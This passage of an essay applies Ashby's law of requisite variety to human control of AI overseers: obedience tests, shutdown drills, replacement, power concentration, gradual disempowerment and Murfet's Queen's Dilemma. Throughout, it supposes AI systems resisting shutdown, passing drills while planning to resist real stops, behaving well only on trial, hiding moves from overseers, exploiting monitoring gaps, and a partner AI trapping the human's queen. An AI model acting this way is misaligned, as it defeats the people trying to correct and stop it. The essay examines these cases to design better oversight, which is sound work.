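In either case, C handles none of the disturbances. Suppose the owner of a water-bath resets its thermostat once a week to one of 16 temperatures. The owner sends four bits a week, while the thermostat makes 700 one-bit corrections at Ashby's rate of 100 a day.

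This works only if R regulates well and obeys. A person in C's position still needs a channel with enough capacity to express what they want, evidence that R is obeying, and the means to replace R if it is not.

### Stating the target

People can select one target from an enormous number in very little time. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, out of about 10⁷³. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would have no realistic chance of finding it. Someone who could ask once a second which half of the remaining atoms contained it would find it in just over four minutes.

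The number of bits therefore seldom prevents people from telling an AI overseer what they want. At roughly one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters carries about twelve times the information needed to pick out the atom. But each question halves the possibilities only if it divides them evenly and the person knows the answer. An AI overseer may also choose the questions, so a bank's managers could answer hundreds about unusual loans without ever discussing whether the overseer has the right idea of a good customer.

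Instructions are also harder to give when they interact. Ashby described a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values. If each input affects a separate part of the machine, a person can set them one at a time, in at most 1,250 trials. If the inputs all interact, the person may have to search about 8 × 10⁶⁹ combinations. A company would have a similar problem if retraining its AI overseer to be stricter about payments also changed how it judged emails. Separate overseers for payments and emails would be easier to instruct, although they might miss harms that involve both.

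A target can have several parts. Ashby's example was a thermostat that should usually stay between 36 and 37°C and, if displaced by 10°, return within a minute. A company could require its AI overseer to keep harm below a certain rate and to leave staff able to inspect the overseer and stop it. Without the second requirement, the overseer could make itself hard to switch off in order to meet its target for harm, and still be following its instructions.

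### Checking that the regulator obeys

A long record of good results does not show that an AI overseer follows its instructions, because it might behave the same way if the instructions changed. Similarly, a thermostat stuck at 20°C seems to work as long as its owner wants 20°C, and the owner discovers the fault only by turning the dial.

People can test whether an AI overseer still follows their instructions by changing its target and checking that the outcome follows. If they choose at random between two settings ten times, an overseer that ignores them has a one in 1,024 chance of matching every time. A company could, for example, tell its overseer to hold all payments over a certain amount, change the amount without warning, and check the results against its bank statements rather than the overseer's own report, which could be wrong or dishonest. A second AI overseer is a weaker check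 than bank statements, since different models often make the same mistakes.

Drills in which people order the AI overseer to shut down are useful too. If it complies in all 300 of 300 drills, the company can be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 1% of similar orders. But an overseer that recognises drills might comply with them and resist a real shutdown. The drills should therefore resemble real shutdowns as closely as possible, and people should be able to stop the overseer without its cooperation.

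### Replacing the regulator

Ashby regarded making a regulator as itself an act of regulation, because the maker has to reach a goal despite all the ways of getting it wrong. He thought that perhaps the most obvious way for one machine to select another is by veto. One part keeps rejecting the states of another until an acceptable one appears, then lets it stay.

People can choose an AI overseer by trying out candidates, without understanding how they work. If one candidate in twenty is suitable, they will need twenty trials on average. But they must be able to recognise a bad candidate, and it must not do lasting damage during its trial. A candidate that behaves well only while on trial would still pass.

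An overseer is harder to replace once work depends on it. Suppose an AI overseer checks all 200,000 of the invented fleet's daily actions and the company switches it off. The twenty reviewers can check 6,000 actions a day, so the company must either stop 97% of the work or let most of it continue unchecked. Managers facing that choice may keep an overseer they no longer trust. The decision would be much easier with a tested replacement on standby, or with staff who could still do some of the work themselves.

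### Who sets the target

Ashby's diagram does not specify who C is. *The Alignment Trap* asks of AI safety research, "controllable by whom, and aligned with whose values?" It argues that methods for controlling AI create tools that any sufficiently powerful government or company could use, and so might enable dangerous concentrations of power.

Ashby put Hitler's own power of regulation at one man-power. It follows from Ashby's account of perfect regulation that a dictator with perfectly obedient regulators would need that capacity only to choose targets. Real dictators have depended on officials and soldiers, some of whom refused orders. An AI system that replaced them and obeyed every order would remove this check.

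Obedience to C is therefore good for the public only if the right people hold C's position and others can remove them. A company might require two departments to approve any change to its AI overseer's target and keep a record that a public authority can inspect. This would slow urgent corrections, so the company could allow one person to stop the system but require several to redirect it.

### Does the law make control impossible?

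Some people argue from Ashby's law that nobody can control an AI system more capable than themselves. They reason that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates, and that a more capable system can do more distinguishable things than its overseers can. If so, people must lose control as AI improves.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet makes a cautious version of the claim in *The Queen's Dilemma*, writing that the law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". When a reader asked how this followed from Ashby's game, Murfet replied that he had in mind a world full of advanced AI systems that produce disturbances, so that people need a correction channel with enough capacity to deal with them. The theorem supports this version, which does not rule out such a channel.

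The stronger argument relies on the popular version of the law, which counts everything the system can do rather than only the disturbances that need different responses. If an AI system can take a million different actions but its overseers need only 12 different responses to keep the outcome acceptable, the overseers need 3.6 bits of variety rather than the 19.9 bits required for a separate response to every action.

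A chess program, for instance, can play far more games than its owner could follow, but hardly any of that variety affects what the owner needs to keep steady. The argument looks more convincing if control means control over the AI itself. Chin and colleagues list several sources, including Yampolskiy (2020), that describe loss of control this way. They prefer to define control as reliably getting what people want, and in that sense most of the AI's variety may not matter.

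People can also use machines, such as Ashby's thermostat, that have more regulating capacity than they do. Ashby wrote that when one regulator, R1, builds another, R2, "the capacity of R2 is not bounded by that of R1". Such a machine helps people only if it does what they want.

The argument for impossibility has some force here, because R depends on seeing D's move before replying, and a deceptive AI system could prevent that. In the three-by-three game, R always wins when it can see D's move. If R cannot see the move and D plays at random, R wins a third of the time. If R trusts a false report of the move, it always loses, because the right reply to one row gives the wrong letter in the other two.

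If D can see R's choice first, D can force any of the three outcomes, since every column contains all three letters. D then controls the outcome instead of R, although both have the same moves as before. An AI system that could read its overseers' plans while hiding its own could gain a similar advantage.

An opponent can also exploit gaps that random disturbances would rarely expose. In Ashby's table with five disturbances and four responses, R can achieve b against three of the five rows. R therefore succeeds 60% of the time if D picks rows at random, but never if D picks only the other two. An AI system that looks for ways around its limits could exploit a weakness every time, even if ordinary errors expose it only once in 10,000 actions.

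The law sets a conditional limit on control. If an AI system can produce disturbances that need different responses faster than people and their tools can detect and respond to them, and nothing else absorbs the excess, some of those disturbances will get through. Whether a particular system can do this depends on its abilities, permissions and aims. Barriers, such as having no connection to a bank's payment network, are especially valuable against deception because they work even when nobody sees what the system is doing.

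### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose control without any AI system deceiving or disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen through small improvements in AI, with no coordinated attempt to seize power. They write that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because these institutions needed people to take part. If AI outcompetes people in work, decision-making, art and companionship, that need will weaken.

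Taxation is one of their examples. Suppose a government raises 70% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. If half the population refused to pay, it would lose 35% of its income. If AI companies later supplied most of the revenue and people only 20%, the same protest would cost it 10%. The government might still respond to its citizens, but it would have less to lose by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. People might try to protect their economic position through the state and public opinion, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have a reason to influence both, and growing wealth with which to do so. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over culture, which might make it harder to organise resistance.

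In Ashby's terms, an institution's regulators can work very well and obey it completely while the people it is supposed to serve lose their influence over the target. Chin and colleagues cite Bales (2024), who distinguishes domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, from incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get desirable things. Bales also describes disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised in this sense and still live comfortably, at least for a time.

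*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. It describes another such scenario, in which AI systems come to run society without people challenging them. The criticism is a reasonable objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, because people who see their influence shrinking can strike, vote, sue or pass laws while these methods still work. But the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make resistance harder the longer people waited.

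The historical claim that institutions serve people only because they need them also seems too strong. Many governments pay pensions to people who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and their working relatives care what happens to them, so the example shows that people have sources of influence besides their own labour, not what would happen if most of those sources weakened together. Ashby's theorem cannot settle this, because it does not explain why a government chooses one target over another.

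According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from having too much, and strengthening human influence. The loss will be hard to measure, because a country can hold regular elections even if the results hardly change what its institutions do.

### The Queen's Dilemma

Murfet's essay describes a similar loss of influence inside a single partnership. In a chess game, one AI plays White, and a person and another AI play Black together. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die. The AI partner makes all the other moves and can also move the queen. The die represents the speed of AI systems relative to people.

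If the person tells the partner to put winning above everything else, the partner may arrange the pieces so that the queen can hardly move, to limit the damage from the person's mistakes. The person could still make any legal queen move after a six, but would have much less control in practice. Murfet argues that even AI systems that genuinely pursue human goals might restrict human agency in this way.

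A queen in the centre of an empty chessboard has 27 moves. With the option to pass, the person has 28 choices, or 4.8 bits, on each turn. If the partner leaves the queen only three moves, the person has four choices, or two bits. Even these figures may overstate the person's influence, because none of the four choices affects the result if the partner can win or lose just as easily after any of them.

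Murfet describes this as control in both directions, since the person sets the machine's policy and the machine shapes the situations in which the person acts. Methods of oversight may add to the problem. For example, if developers restrict an AI system to plans that people can check, the need to succeed at the task may favor plans that people can't check.

One reply is that the person wants to play, not just win. A perfectly aligned partner would either give up some chance of winning to leave the person more control, or include the person's wish for control in its definition of winning. Either way, the dilemma would disappear. If the partner is not perfectly aligned, the person still has some bargaining power, because they can threaten to make bad queen moves unless it gives them more freedom. The partner could prevent this by trapping the queen, but would then have to play without its strongest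 piece.

Murfet accepted that one might in principle give the machine an exact trade-off between agency and success. The machine would then give the person just enough freedom to spoil the game as much as they preferred, which he did not see as a fundamental problem. But, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he was not fully convinced that agency can be part of a score for winning. He was more interested in how AI systems might learn that people are less competent and build this pattern into their behaviour.

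Ashby's diagram explains much of the dilemma. A regulator treats an influence from C as an instruction and one from D as a disturbance. A thermostat turns up the heating if someone cools the room by opening a window, but turns it down if they lower the dial. The chess player gives one instruction as C, to win, and then intervenes in the game directly. A partner that aims only at winning treats the player's bad queen move as a disturbance to prevent or correct.

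The same thing could happen in a shop where a manager raises a price by hand and an AI pricing system lowers it again an hour later. The system is working as designed, so the manager needs a way to change its target, or an explicit rule that it must leave manual prices alone.

This suggests treating people's influence as part of the target, but the number of options they have is a poor measure of it. A partner required to keep ten queen moves available could keep ten useless ones. A better measure is whether different choices by the person lead to different outcomes. Designers still have to decide how much worse an outcome they will accept so that people can affect it.

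Another reader thought people should keep control until they are reasonably sure that AI systems fully share their values. The reader questioned whether they should keep it permanently, because control by people less intelligent than the AI systems might not produce the best world. Murfet answered that people can probably never know that alignment is complete. Even a small gap in alignment could become serious if most AI systems tend to turn people's real control into formal control. His answer is a good reason to keep a way of correcting AI systems, though it does not require people to approve every action.

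### What each arrangement leaves to people

A company can keep people in charge in several ways. They can approve every action, handle only the exceptions that an AI overseer refers to them, set its targets and audit the results, or reserve the right to stop it. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one, so an arrangement that leaves fewer decisions to people does not always leave them less control. For the fleet, these arrangements would deal with different failures:

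| Failure | Approve every action | Handle exceptions | Set targets and audit | Right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obviously harmful action | Prevented if the reviewer notices | Prevented if referred in time | Found afterwards, if sampled | Usually too late |
| A kind of harm the AI overseer never flags | Prevented if the reviewer recognises it | Missed | Found eventually in random samples | No help until somebody notices |
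| Harm built up from harmless-looking actions | Usually missed | Usually missed | Found if auditors check outcomes | Halted once found |
| A badly chosen target | Some bad actions refused, target unchanged | Usually missed | Corrected if auditors question it | Halted but not corrected |
| An error that doubles every minute | Slowed, because each step waits | Slowed if referred actions wait | Found too late | Halted if an alarm works in time |
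| An AI overseer that hides its failures | Less harmful, because people see the actions | Missed | Found only with independent evidence | Halted if the stop bypasses the overseer |

*Approving every action* may not give people the most control, even though it gives them the most decisions. Reading all the fleet's actions would take 667 reviewers. If they noticed 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would stop about 27 of the 200 harmful actions each day. However, the agents would have to wait for approval, which slows a spreading error even if reviewers do not understand it.

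*Handling exceptions* takes only about 14 reviewers, but the filter becomes the regulator for every case it does not refer to them. Reviewers who see only difficult cases may also lose the everyday practice they need to judge those cases.

If people set targets and audit the results, a single decision can affect all 200,000 actions. Five reviewers who check 1,500 random actions a day would find about ten harmful ones a week. If harm doubled, they would find about 21 and would probably notice the increase within a week or two. They would prevent very few individual harms themselves, so this arrangement is not enough by itself for actions that nobody can undo.

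The right to stop requires the least of people, since the decision between stopping and continuing carries at most one bit. It can prevent enormous harm if somebody learns of the danger in time and the stop works without the AI overseer's help. However, people cannot use it to improve a system that is only moderately bad. The right may also be useless in practice if stopping is too disruptive, as it could be for a company with no replacement overseer.

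These methods work better in combination, but they take up the same reviewers' time. At the rate in Anthropic's customer data, about 1,600 of the fleet's daily actions would be irreversible. Reviewers could decide whether to approve all of these and the 4,186 actions that the filter flags, at most 5,786 in total. If other staff did the repairs, the twenty reviewers would have time for only 214 random checks a day. They would find one harmful action about every five days through these checks, and could take a month to notice that harm had doubled. The company could free more time for random checks by building backups that make some of the irreversible actions reversible.

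None of these arrangements would reliably catch gradual disempowerment, because each lets the organisation that runs the system set the target. A company could audit its AI overseer perfectly and keep the power to stop it while pursuing a target that harms everyone outside the company. Those people need their own ways to change the target, such as courts, elections and a public authority with the power to intervene. They also need these institutions to keep responding to them when AI does most of the institutions' work.
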